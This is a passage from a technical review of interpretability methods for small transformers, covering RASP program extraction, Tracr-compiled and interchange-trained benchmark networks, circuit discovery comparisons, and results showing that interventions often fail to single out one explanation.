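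For a feed-forward layer, the library holds functions such as "do nothing" and "harden", which sets the largest entry of a vector to 1 and the rest to 0. Researchers test a function by applying it to the layer's input variable and fitting the linear map that best turns the result into the layer's real output. They then run the network with the function and linear map in place of the layer.

In the published programs, the library covered 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of feed-forward operations. The pipeline is automatic up to that point, but a person still has to interpret most of the operations. Labelled rows and columns make this much easier than reading raw weights, though it still involves some judging by eye, as the early attention comparisons did.

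### Match accuracy and the experiments

Huang and colleagues measure success by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the pruned network makes the same prediction as the original at every position that counted in training. The program therefore has to reproduce the original network's mistakes as well as its correct answers. They count an extraction as successful if match accuracy is at least 90%, a threshold they say they chose by "common sense".

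The 90% threshold is stricter for tasks with longer outputs. If a program agrees with the network on each token independently 99.9% of the time, it will match on only about 90% of 100-token outputs. When the answer is a single token, a program can disagree with the network on one answer in ten and still pass. The rule for accepting library matrices would also allow a program at 90% after pruning to fall to 85.5%, although on average match accuracy was 95% both before and after the replacements.

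Huang and colleagues trained networks with one, two or four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens. They tested the networks and ran the extraction on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so a program that agreed with the network only on short inputs would fail. For each task, they trained networks with all 108 combinations of five settings and kept the one that did best on long inputs. The main results therefore describe the best network for each task, and it may be harder to extract a program from a typical one.

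### Which networks gave short programs

Zhou and colleagues' conjecture links short programs to success on longer inputs. If the networks that succeed on longer inputs run such programs, extraction should work on them and fail on the others, which is mostly what happened. The table counts a network as length-generalizing if it got at least 90% right on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

| Kind of task | Length-generalizing | Of these, extracted | Not length-generalizing | Of these, extracted |
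|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The algorithmic tasks on which no network generalized to longer inputs were parity, binary addition and copying strings with many repeats. For a formal language, which is a set of strings defined by a rule, the network has to predict at each step which symbols may come next.

Extraction could also work on one network and fail on another trained on the same task. It worked on a two-layer network that copied strings without repeated tokens and scored 99.1% on the longest inputs. It failed on a four-layer network that was perfect on lengths up to 50 but scored 0% on the longest inputs. It also failed on earlier snapshots of the two-layer network, including one that was already 99.9% accurate on short inputs and 81.0% accurate on the longest.

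The pattern is looser when only the random starting weights change. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with the same settings for each of the eight tasks:

| Task | Length-generalizing | Extracted | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| most frequent token | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| majority of 0s and 1s | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| copying, no repeated token | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| copying, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 | 4 |
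| copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| counting between two numbers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Whether a network generalizes and whether a program can be extracted from it are strongly associated, but neither guarantees the other. Extraction produced programs from two networks for the interleaved majorities task although neither generalized, and it produced none from three networks that generalized on copying strings without repeated pairs.

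On the task of finding the most frequent token, pruning left the ten networks with seven different sets of connections, but all ten gave the same program, because a program doesn't record which head does what. The complete programs with 56 and 16,201,616 lines also reduced to the same three lines. The program averages the one-hot vectors of all the tokens, uses the averages as output scores, and predicts the token with the highest score. On "abbcb", ignoring special tokens, the averages are 0.2 for "a", 0.6 for "b" and 0.2 for "c", so the answer is "b".

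### Comparing extracted programs with earlier hypotheses

Copying without repeated tokens gives the cleanest agreement with a candidate that people had written down beforehand. Zhou and colleagues had proposed that a transformer copies by a two-step lookup, and every operation in the extracted program has a match in the library. Its core is:

```
a1 = aggregate(select(k=pos, q=pos, op="k==q-1"), token)
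a2 = aggregate(select(k=a1, q=token, op="k==q"), token)
```

The first line stores at each position the token that came just before it. The second finds the earlier position whose stored token equals the current token, and copies what stands there. Suppose the network has to copy 7, 2, 5 and has so far written the 7:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `token` | start | 7 | 2 | 5 | separator | 7 |
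| `a1` | none | start | 7 | 2 | 5 | separator |

Position 5 holds a 7, and the earlier position with a 7 in `a1` is position 2, so the network outputs 2 next. Interpretability researchers call a head that performs the second step an induction head. Special rules for the separator make the first output token correct, and a bias makes the network output the end marker when no other token scores highly.

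In a network trained to copy backwards, the head instead finds the earlier copy of the current token and retrieves the token before it. After writing "e" for "abcde", the network looks up the "e" and copies the "d". This program has no `length`, `opp` or `flip`. It doesn't conflict with Weiss and colleagues' reversing program, because their encoder outputs the whole string at once and has to handle repeated letters, whereas this network can look at what it has just written. But a tester who probed this network for `opp` would be looking for a variable that its program doesn't need.

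The sorting network has one layer and receives lists without repeats. Its selector gives the highest score to the smallest number above the current one, and lower scores to numbers further above it. Given 10, 15, 4, 9, the separator selects the smallest number, 4. The 4 then selects mostly 9, the 9 selects mostly 10, and so on. Softmax leaves some weight on the other larger numbers, so a feed-forward step replaces the mixture with its largest entry. No number in the list is larger than 15, so at 15 the attention spreads out, and the same feed-forward step turns the resulting mixture into the end marker. No library function matched the feed-forward step, and Huang and colleagues worked out what it does from sample inputs and outputs.

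Extraction gave two different kinds of program for copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats. One uses a feed-forward step to combine tokens into triples, and the other uses only `select` and `aggregate`.

The program does not need attention for languages in which the current symbol alone determines which symbols may follow. For strings made of one or more "a"s, then "b"s, and so on up to "e", the extracted program is a single table from each symbol to its allowed successors. This table would show a tester who had proposed a more elaborate program that the model uses a simpler one.

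#### Brackets

The bracket languages in these experiments have one type of bracket and a limit on the nesting depth. For a limit of four, the program averages all positions evenly to get the shares of start tokens, opening brackets and closing brackets. A feed-forward step then compares the shares. An opening bracket may follow if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the start token's share. A closing bracket may follow if opening brackets have the larger share, and the string may end if the two shares are equal.

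On "§(()", the shares of "§", "(" and ")" are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The share of "(" exceeds that of ")" by 1/4, which is less than four times the share of "§", so another "(" may follow. A ")" may also follow, but the string may not end yet. As in Wen and colleagues' uniform-attention construction, the start token's share makes the comparison work at any length.

For depth limits of 2 and 12, the extracted selectors weight opening and closing brackets unequally, and the feed-forward step has to compensate. Huang and colleagues describe the rest of these programs as more complicated variants of the same algorithm. If a head gave each "(" twice the weight of a ")" or a start token, for example, the shares on the balanced string "§(())" would be 1/7 for the start token, 4/7 for opening brackets and 2/7 for closing ones. The program could then recognize a balanced string by checking that the opening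 share is exactly double the closing share. A strict comparison with the even selector would reject these networks, even though they also count brackets.

### What a failed extraction shows

Huang and colleagues anticipate the objection that their method fails on many networks. They reply that a network that doesn't generalize to longer inputs probably relies on heuristics, so nobody should expect to get a short RASP program from it. On this view, the failure is evidence about the network rather than a flaw in the method.

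They have some evidence for this. When they kept the original layer normalization and only pruned, most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections, so normalization wasn't the only obstacle. They also took six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate on lengths up to 50 but poor on the longest inputs, and repeated the first stage of the extraction on the short inputs alone. Three now passed. In the other three, linearizing normalization still brought match accuracy close to zero, so their computation seems complicated even where their answers are right. The three that passed may have short programs for short inputs, but such programs can't explain why the networks fail on long ones.

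The five formal languages on which networks generalized but extraction failed are harder to explain this way. In all five, the network stopped matching the original once its normalization was made linear. The clearest example is the bracket language with a depth limit of three. Its network was 100% accurate at every length tested, and extraction succeeded for limits of 2, 4 and 12. A short program for a limit of three certainly exists, because changing the 4 to a 3 in the program above gives one. The network may run a different algorithm, or a similar one that uses normalization in a way that no constant can replace. Huang and colleagues accept that their method can miss a short program when the linear assumption fails, but say this appears to be uncommon. That is a little optimistic for formal languages, since extraction failed on five of 14.

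In another of the five cases, the failure agrees with theory. The language contains the strings of 0s, 1s and 2s whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted form of D-RASP, without `pos` and with rounded values, computes exactly the same functions as C-RASP, an existing dialect based on counting. C-RASP cannot express this language. They suspect that the network scored 100% because the random test strings were too easy to expose its errors. Match accuracy has the same weakness, since a program and a network can agree on random strings and differ on rare ones.

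If extraction fails, that is a reason to go back to interchange interventions, which don't need normalization to be linear. If it succeeds but the extracted program looks different from the candidate, the two need a closer comparison, because programs written differently can compute the same function. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague et al., 2026) describes a tool that can automatically check whether two C-RASP programs accept the same strings. Programs that pass this check may still take different steps.

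### Networks trained to be readable

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman et al.) avoids the extraction problem by restricting a transformer so that every part of it corresponds to a line of code. Each variable has its own slots in the residual stream, and each layer appends its output instead of adding it. Most heads read one position at a time, chosen by a rule that pairs each query value with one key value. Each feed-forward layer reads two variables and is small enough to write out as a lookup table. Training starts with soft, random versions of these choices and gradually makes them definite. The resulting Python program is functionally identical to the network, so match accuracy doesn't need to be measured.

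On Weiss and colleagues' tasks, with inputs of at most 8 tokens (16 for brackets), the best networks scored above 98% on every task except listing tokens by frequency, where they reached 75.69%. Accuracy fell on longer inputs and larger alphabets. In the hardest setting, it fell over 50 percentage points more than it did for ordinary transformers. Friedman and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of training with all-or-nothing choices, because training failed to find a perfect program for many of the tasks even though one exists within their restrictions.

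An exact program can also be hard to understand. In the heuristic sorting program, one head looks for a 1 if its position is early in the string and for a 4 if it is late, and adjusts the odds of those digits accordingly. On a simpler task, recalling the number that followed a letter earlier in the input, training produced the same two-step lookup that Huang and colleagues extracted for copying.

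Zhang, Bi and colleagues (*Weights to Code*, 2026) restrict the network further by making each variable a single number. Each head ends up copying one number from one position. After training, they test whether the head always looks a fixed distance back, or always picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. They fit the feed-forward parts with symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that matches the inputs and outputs. The formula recovered for deciding whether the last two bits differ simplifies to `x + y − 2xy`, which is exact. The extracted programs were fully accurate on most of the whole-number tasks, but their accuracy was 0.98 on balanced brackets, 0.67 on a division task and 0.02 on a simulation of magnetic motion.

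The architecture also affects which program a network learns. A network that has to output the larger of the last two numbers usually takes the previous number and adds the amount, if any, by which the current one exceeds it. When Zhang and colleagues removed the feed-forward parts, the network instead learned a head that finds the larger number and copies it. Similarly, a network simulating a spring usually learned `y(t) = y(t−1) − y(t−2) + x(t)`. When they hid the last two outputs, it learned the equivalent formula `y(t) = −y(t−3) + x(t) + x(t−1)`. A program extracted from a restricted network is therefore reliable evidence about that network, but an ordinary transformer trained on the same data may compute the answer another way.

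## Testing the methods on transformers compiled from known programs

When a test rejects a program for an ordinarily trained network, either the program or the test may be wrong, and there is no known correct answer to check against. Some researchers have used circuits worked out by hand as a substitute, a circuit being the set of components and connections that carry out a task. One widely used circuit describes how the language model GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, swapped activations in that model and found that some components outside the circuit affected the answer more than some inside it.

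A network built directly from a program provides a better answer key for testing these methods. Tracr, the RASP compiler by Lindner and colleagues, turns a program into transformer weights without any training, so a tester can run a method on the weights and check whether it finds the original program.

### From operations to weights

Tracr traces the program into a graph with one node for each operation. It then lists the values that each s-op can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite. Next, it turns each node into a piece of a transformer. An elementwise map becomes a feed-forward layer, which is a lookup table for categories such as letters. For numbers, the layer divides the input range into small intervals and assigns an output to each. A selector becomes a head's query–key matrix, `W_QK`, and the aggregate that uses it becomes the head's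 `W_OV` matrix.

Tracr then places the pieces in layers so that each comes after the pieces it depends on. Every s-op gets its own directions in the residual stream, orthogonal to those of every other s-op, and keeps them through every layer. A categorical s-op has one direction per category, and a numerical one has a single direction along which the activation equals the number. The result is a standard transformer without layer normalization.

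The layer placement is always correct but sometimes uses more layers than necessary. The compiled reversing network in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* has three layers, although the program needs only two.

A candidate program may also need rewriting before it compiles, because Tracr does not accept selectors joined by "and" or "or". Weiss and colleagues' sorting program uses a combined selector to handle repeated tokens. Lindner and colleagues instead add a small multiple of the index to each token to break ties, so their compiled network runs a slightly different program.

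### One program, layer by layer

Their main example computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiled network has 14 directions in its residual stream. Twelve hold the input encoding, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. On "§xacx", the residual stream changes as follows:

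| Part of the network | What it writes | Values at x, a, c, x |
|---|---|---|
| attention, layer 1 | nothing | |
| feed-forward, layer 1 | `is_x` | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| attention, layer 2 | `frac_prevs` | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| feed-forward, layer 2 | nothing | |

The program needs only one feed-forward layer and one head, but each transformer layer starts with attention, so the compiler adds two idle parts.

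The selector `prevs` starts as a matrix with a 1 wherever the key's index is at most the query's index, and a 0 elsewhere. The compiler adds 1/2 for the start token and multiplies everything by 100. At the "c", the scores are 100 for the first "x", the "a" and the "c", 0 for the last "x", and 50 for the start token. After softmax, the three selected letters have a weight of 1/3 each and the start token has about 6 × 10⁻²³. The head averages `is_x` over the selected letters and gets 1/3. If a row selects nothing, the start token has the highest score and receives nearly all the weight. For counting, the compiler adds 1 instead of 1/2, so that the start token is always selected.

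This small network shows how a probe can mislead. The input encoding has a token direction that is 1 at every "x", so a linear probe can read `is_x` perfectly before the feed-forward layer has computed it. After that layer, the token and `is_x` directions carry the same values, but the head reads only the `is_x` direction, so the output changes when values are swapped along that direction but not along the token direction.

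### Counting a test's mistakes

Calibrating a test requires at least two programs with the same outputs. Suppose we compile two string-reversing programs into transformers, the one that averages and the one that marks the position without a right-hand neighbour and reads its index. Both networks turn "abcde" into "edcba". We then check each program against each network. A sound test accepts the two correct pairings and rejects the two wrong ones.

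If we swap `opp` at position 0 from "xyz" into "abcde", both programs predict "c" and both networks output it, so the test wrongly accepts every pairing of program and network. Swapping the mark works better. Position 2 is marked in "xyz", so copying its mark to position 2 of "abcde" leaves two marked positions, 2 and 4. Their average is 3, so the neighbour program predicts that position 0 will output "d". In the averaging network, copying anything from position 2 of "xyz" to position 2 of "abcde" leaves the first output at "e", so the test correctly rejects the neighbour program.

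With many such pairs, the tester can count both kinds of error. If a test rejects 2 of 50 true programs and accepts 10 of 50 rivals, its observed false-rejection rate is 4% and its observed false-acceptance rate is 20%. If a test accepts none of 50 rivals, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-acceptance rate is still about 6%.

Tracr labels each direction with the variable it represents. These labels would reveal the answer to any method that has to search for an alignment, so the tester should hide them and search as freely for the rival program's variables as for the true program's. Lindner and colleagues note that compiled variables also line up with single coordinates of the residual stream, which makes them unusually easy to find. They suggest rotating the coordinates, after which the tester would probably need a search such as DAS.

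### Early results on compiled networks

Most of the published checks concern circuit discovery, which aims to identify the connections a network uses but not what they compute. The best-known method is ACDC, the search algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It works backwards from the output and removes each connection if doing so changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. On two Tracr networks, one that computes the fraction of "x"s and one that reverses its input, ACDC exactly recovered the true circuits, which have 10 and 15 connections.

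In these runs, ACDC removed a connection by setting its activation to zero. The idle parts of a compiled network output zero anyway, so removing them changes nothing. Trained networks have few parts like that, so the perfect score shows that the algorithm works as intended but is little evidence of how it performs on harder cases.

*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports another perfect result, an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 1.0 on four compiled tasks. The AUC is 1 when a method ranks every true part of the circuit above every other part, and 0.5 when the ranking is random. The method normally compares inputs that use the circuit with inputs that don't. But a compiled network does only one task, so every input uses its circuit, and the researchers concede that active heads are then "obviously more likely to be involved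 in the circuit".

### TracrBench

Two or four networks are too few to measure an error rate. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 RASP programs and the transformers compiled from them. Most of the programs have around six RASP operations, but the longest has 43. The largest network has 2.7 million parameters.

The researchers used language models to write many of the programs and checked each one in five steps. The program had to run without errors, match an equivalent Python function on 1,000 inputs, pass Tracr's validator and compile. The compiled transformer also had to give the right outputs on the same inputs. An early version of GPT-4 wrote 49 acceptable programs, and the researchers wrote the rest by hand.

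They also used 101 of the tasks to test how well language models write RASP. GPT-4-turbo, given 20 example programs and five attempts per task, solved 57 of the 101. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. These 2024 results are a poor guide to what current models can do, but they suggest why researchers had so few compiled networks to work with.

### Weights unlike trained ones

The main objection to compiled networks is that they don't resemble trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, each variable has its own directions, and attention is nearly all-or-nothing. Thurnherr and Scheurer accept this and recommend their collection for testing methods but not for developing them. In their view, a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, so failing on a compiled network would count against it. Lindner and colleagues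 call success on compiled networks a "minimum bar", but caution that a good method might rely on some feature of trained networks that compiled ones lack. The method based on sparse autoencoders is nearly an example, because it could not use its usual comparison between inputs.

They also compressed compiled networks to make them more realistic, training a single matrix to project the residual stream into fewer directions while keeping all other weights fixed. The network that computes the fraction of "x"s worked as well with 6 directions as with its original 14. The matrix discarded the directions for "a", "b" and "c", which the task doesn't need, and made the position directions overlap.

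Compression was less faithful on sorting. The compressed network was almost perfectly accurate, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). The compiled network stores each token's target position as a one-hot vector, while the compressed network seems to store it as a single number. The compressed network probably still follows the same steps, but the compiler's labels no longer describe it exactly.

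### Planting a program by training

A different approach is to start from random weights and train the network to obey the program. Geiger, Wu and colleagues had proposed interchange intervention training, which turns the interchange test into a training loss. In the notation of the IIA formula, the loss on base `b` and source `s` is

`Loss( P(b; V ← V(s)), N(b; L ← L(s)) )`.

Gradient descent changes the network's weights until its output after each swap matches the program's.

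Gupta and colleagues noticed that this training never swaps the parts of the network that have no counterpart in the program, so those parts can still affect the answer. In a version of their example, the program computes 3*x* + 2 in one step, and the network adds up three components whose values are 3*x* + 2, *x* and −*x*. Only the first is aligned with the program. With base 1 and source 4, swapping the first component gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which matches the program's output. Every such swap succeeds, so IIA is 100%. But swapping the component that holds *x* gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, when the answer should still be 5.

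Their strict version of the training adds a second loss. If `U` is a component outside the alignment and `y_b` is the correct answer for the base, this loss is

`Loss( y_b, N(b; U ← U(s)) )`.

It penalizes the network whenever swapping an unaligned component changes the answer. A third loss rewards correct answers without any swaps.

The InterpBench collection contains 86 networks trained in this way. For 85 of them, the program comes from Tracr, and 59 of those programs were taken from TracrBench. The remaining network follows a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit for completing names. Gupta and colleagues gave the networks up to four heads per layer, usually more than the program needs, and assigned the program's heads to randomly chosen heads in the network, so a method has to identify which heads matter.

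| | Compiled | Interchange training | Strict training |
|---|---|---|---|
| difference between its weights and ordinarily trained ones (Kullback–Leibler divergence) | 6.87 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| correlation with an ordinarily trained network as ACDC removes parts | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| effect of unaligned components | very small | often large | almost none |

The divergence compares the distributions of weight values in networks that compute the fraction of "x"s. The correlation, averaged over five tasks, is based on accuracy as ACDC removed more and more of each network. By these measures, strict training resolves much of the objection about weights. It made the networks slightly less like ordinary ones than the looser training did, but Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to mean much.

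### How reliable the planted key is

In 16 networks, swapping any single unaligned component changed the answer at most 9% of the time, and almost never in most networks. Replacing an unaligned component's activation with its average had equally little effect.

But replacing all the unaligned components with their averages at once did much more damage. Accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. On the task of computing the fraction of "x"s, the network's answer was never within 0.05 of the correct one. It was within 0.25, which is a large error for a number between 0 and 1, only 84% of the time.

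Gupta and colleagues suggest that so many simultaneous replacements push the activations outside their normal range, which can also happen in ordinary networks. Another possible reason is that training swapped only one unaligned component at a time, so others could compensate for it. To discourage this in the 69 networks they added later, they gave every unaligned component a 50% chance of being swapped in the same run. If a method reports an unaligned component as important, the method may be wrong, or the network may have learned something the key doesn't include.

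The planted key also does not specify attention patterns. The training swaps whole heads and feed-forward layers, so it requires a head's output to play the role the program assigns to it but does not constrain the head's queries, keys and values. A planted head could produce the right output with an attention pattern quite unlike the selector. Calibrating a comparison of attention patterns therefore requires compiled networks, where the selector fixes the pattern. The planted key does not specify which directions inside a component hold a variable, either. Gupta and colleagues propose training at that finer level as future work, so that the networks could also test DAS.

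Both collections leave out networks that run no short program. Friedman and colleagues' heuristic sorting program shows that training can produce something like this. Researchers can use compiled and planted networks to measure how often a test confuses one program with another, but not how often it accepts a short program for a network that runs a mixture of heuristics.

### Which circuit methods did best

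Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC with four alternatives on the 16 planted networks. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep or, in a second version, which connections to keep. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients, and a variant with integrated gradients smooths this estimate. The effect size in the table is the chance that ACDC has the higher AUC when one score is drawn at random for each method, so 0.5 means no difference.

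| Compared with ACDC | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| subnetwork probing, components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| subnetwork probing, connections | 0.54 | 0.028 |
| edge attribution patching | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| edge attribution patching, integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.099 |

An earlier comparison on a few tasks had found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good, but the larger collection showed a difference between them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC also beats the connection version of subnetwork probing. That difference is statistically significant, but its effect size of 0.54 is below 0.56, the threshold for a small effect on their own scale. In practice, three of the five methods performed about equally well.

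The ranking may partly reflect how they trained the networks. They continued training until every swap succeeded, which left very small gradients, and they suspect this handicapped the gradient-based methods. The results are from 2024 and cover only small networks that each perform one task. They show how well a method finds the components that matter, which helps in choosing an alignment, but they don't test what those components compute.

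### Recognizing a shared program

Planted networks can also test methods that deal with programs rather than components. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to measure whether two networks run the same program without having to identify the program.

The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers from 1 to 10 contains each number exactly once. Six RASP programs perform this task. Four sort the list and then check the result, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates, which is enough because ten different numbers from 1 to 10 must include them all. One of these replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checks for repeats. For example, with lists of three numbers, 3, 1, 2 becomes 2, 0, 1 and passes, while 1, 2, 2 becomes 0, 1, 1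 and fails.

Sun and Toneva compiled the six programs and used strict training to build each one into 100 networks, with 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 heads and widths from 32 to 2,048. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs give little evidence of which program each network runs.

The measure, called congruity, relies on variants, which are networks that share a program but differ in other ways. The distance between two networks is the error left after fitting a linear map from one network's activations to the other's, in both directions. To compare networks A and B, each round makes two checks:

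1. Is a variant of A at least as close to A as B is?
2. Is a variant of B at least as close to B as A is?

Congruity is `1 − |s/n − 1|`, where *s* is the number of yes answers over *n* rounds. When A and B run the same program, a variant is no closer than the other network, so about half the answers are yes, and *s*/*n* and congruity are both near 1. When the variants are always closer, *s*/*n* is 2 and congruity is 0.

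Networks compiled from the same program had high congruity. The average was 0.43 across the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding programs, which correspond to yes answers in about 79% and 99.5% of checks. The measure separated the two families almost perfectly and gave intermediate scores to programs that share a sorting step. Sun and Toneva don't make clear whether the 0.43 includes comparisons of each sorting program with itself. If it does, the average for different sorting programs is below 0.43.

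They also tried the measure on language models that fill in the name at the end of a sentence, such as the one about John and Mary. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models of different sizes use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. Congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. These scores agree with the earlier studies, but the families also differ in training data and architecture, which could make their activations differ even if the circuits were the same.

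To apply the measure to a candidate program, a tester could plant the program in many networks and compare them with the trained one. The comparison also requires variants of the trained network, which Sun and Toneva make by altering components that don't affect the network's answers. The planted networks would have to resemble trained ones closely enough that a low score reflects a different program rather than a different kind of training.

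### Reading programs back from compiled weights

Compiling programs can produce any number of training examples, so researchers can also train a network to reverse the compilation. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled them. They then trained a transformer to output each program from its weight matrices, with one matrix per input token.

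The decompiler reproduced 26% of 1,000 new programs exactly. It scored just over 30% on an easier test, in which it predicted each piece of the program after seeing the correct earlier pieces. When it worked from its own output instead, 91% of its programs compiled, and 73% gave the same outputs as the original on the test inputs.

The 73% overstates how often the decompiler found the steps the network runs. In a sample of 10,000 of the random programs, about 60% had the same outputs as at least one other program in the sample, although only about 5% were word-for-word duplicates. Many of the programs counted in the 73% could therefore compute the same outputs as the original by different steps. Others differ from the original only trivially. In one case, the only difference was that one program took the absolute value of a number and the other replaced negative numbers with 0. The number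 was a count, which is never negative, so the two steps always give the same result.

Thurnherr and Riesen don't expect the decompiler to work on trained weights, which are dense, unlike Tracr's sparse ones. They suggest training it on compressed Tracr networks as a step toward handling trained weights. But the sorting example shows that compression can change how a network stores its variables, which would make the training labels slightly wrong. The decompiler also has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles. Huang and colleagues' extraction method needs no library of example programs and works on some ordinarily trained networks.

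## Whether a passed test singles out one program

In the compiled reversing networks, swapping `opp` did not distinguish between two programs, but a different swap did. A tester who has run every swap they can think of may still have accepted the wrong program. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether the usual standards of evidence ever rule out all but one explanation. They borrow a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and modelling assumptions allow only one set of parameters, and call an explanation of a network identifiable if no rival explanation meets the same standards.

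### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a feed-forward network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. The network is so small that they could list the possible explanations instead of searching for a good one.

They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections that give the right answers on their own, and found 85. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logic gates that fit their activations, and found an average of 535.8 consistent labellings per circuit. The number is large partly because a neuron's activations can often be cut in several places. If a neuron holds `p + q`, its value is 0, 1 or 2. A cut between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, while a cut between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. XOR is "OR but not AND", so if two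 neurons both hold `p + q`, either one can be labelled OR and the other AND.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from a formula as someone with a candidate program would. They took two logic formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. Both formulas passed, in 159 different placements in total. Two formulas are a small sample of the 56 ways to write XOR at the formula depth they allow.

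The two searches gave 45,702 explanations of one tiny network. Méloux and colleagues consider most of them incompatible, because they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The total probably exaggerates the disagreement, since adding a connection with little effect to a working circuit gives another working circuit.

The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements for programs rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced both counts, but only up to about four gates. Training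 to a lower loss did not remove the ambiguity.

Apart from added noise, a network with two input bits has four inputs, so a wrong program could fail on only 16 pairs of base and source. Reversing has vastly more pairs, and its rival programs often predict different outputs, so a reversing network should leave less ambiguity. But a rich task doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. These counts are of circuits and don't show how many programs would fit.

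### Alignments without limits

The XOR search tied each variable to a group of neurons. A more flexible alignment gives a wrong program more ways to pass. Distributed alignment search (DAS) allows any rotation of the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replace the rotation with any reversible function `φ`, so that a swap becomes

`h' = φ⁻¹( swap( φ(h_b), φ(h_s) ) )`.

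They prove that, if `φ` can be any such function, every program for a task matches every network that solves it, with an IIA of 100%. The proof rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to place the program's variables in the right order.
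5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Because each input has its own activations, `φ` can label them with whatever values the program's variables take on that input. A swap then produces a combination of labels that need not belong to any real input, so `φ⁻¹` can map it to any activations that give the predicted answer. In the reversing example, the program predicts "cdcba" when `opp` comes from "xyz". Some activations make the network output "cdcba", so `φ⁻¹` can return those. A network that reversed strings with a lookup table would pass the same way.

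Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption if the numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail when the output layer is too narrow to produce every answer, though this seems rare in practice. The fourth still limits the program's depth, because no alignment can fit three dependent steps into a two-layer network.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable `φ` exists, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as `φ` and returned to hierarchical equality, the task with two pairs of objects. The program that computes both equalities now fitted all three layers almost perfectly, whereas with rotations it had fitted the first layer far better than the third. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the method. The same program reached over 80% IIA on a network with random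 weights, where guessing gives about 50%. A program that carries the first object forward stayed near 50% throughout, probably because their `φ` was too small to find the alignment.

They got an even starker result on completing sentences such as "John gave the drink to" with a name. The candidate program has one variable, which records the order of the two names. They tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but the program aligned perfectly with untrained models of every size. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. A perfect score from an alignment this flexible doesn't show what the network learned.

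### Swaps through an unused pathway

Rotations are much less flexible, but they can also produce a misleading success. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how with a network that copies its input. It turns a number `x` into three hidden values and combines them:

`h = (x, 0, x)` and `y = 2·h2 + h3`.

The signal travels through `h3`. The output ignores `h1`, and `h2` is always 0, although changing it would affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call `h1` causally disconnected and `h2` dormant.

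Suppose the base is 1, the source is 5, and we swap along the direction halfway between `h1` and `h2`. The source differs from the base by 4 along `h1`, and the swap splits this difference, adding 2 to each axis. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output one would expect from swapping the variable itself, but the swap leaves `h3` unchanged. It instead uses a difference in `h1`, which the output ignores, to change `h2`, which the network doesn't normally use. Swapping `h1` alone or `h2` alone doesn't change the output.

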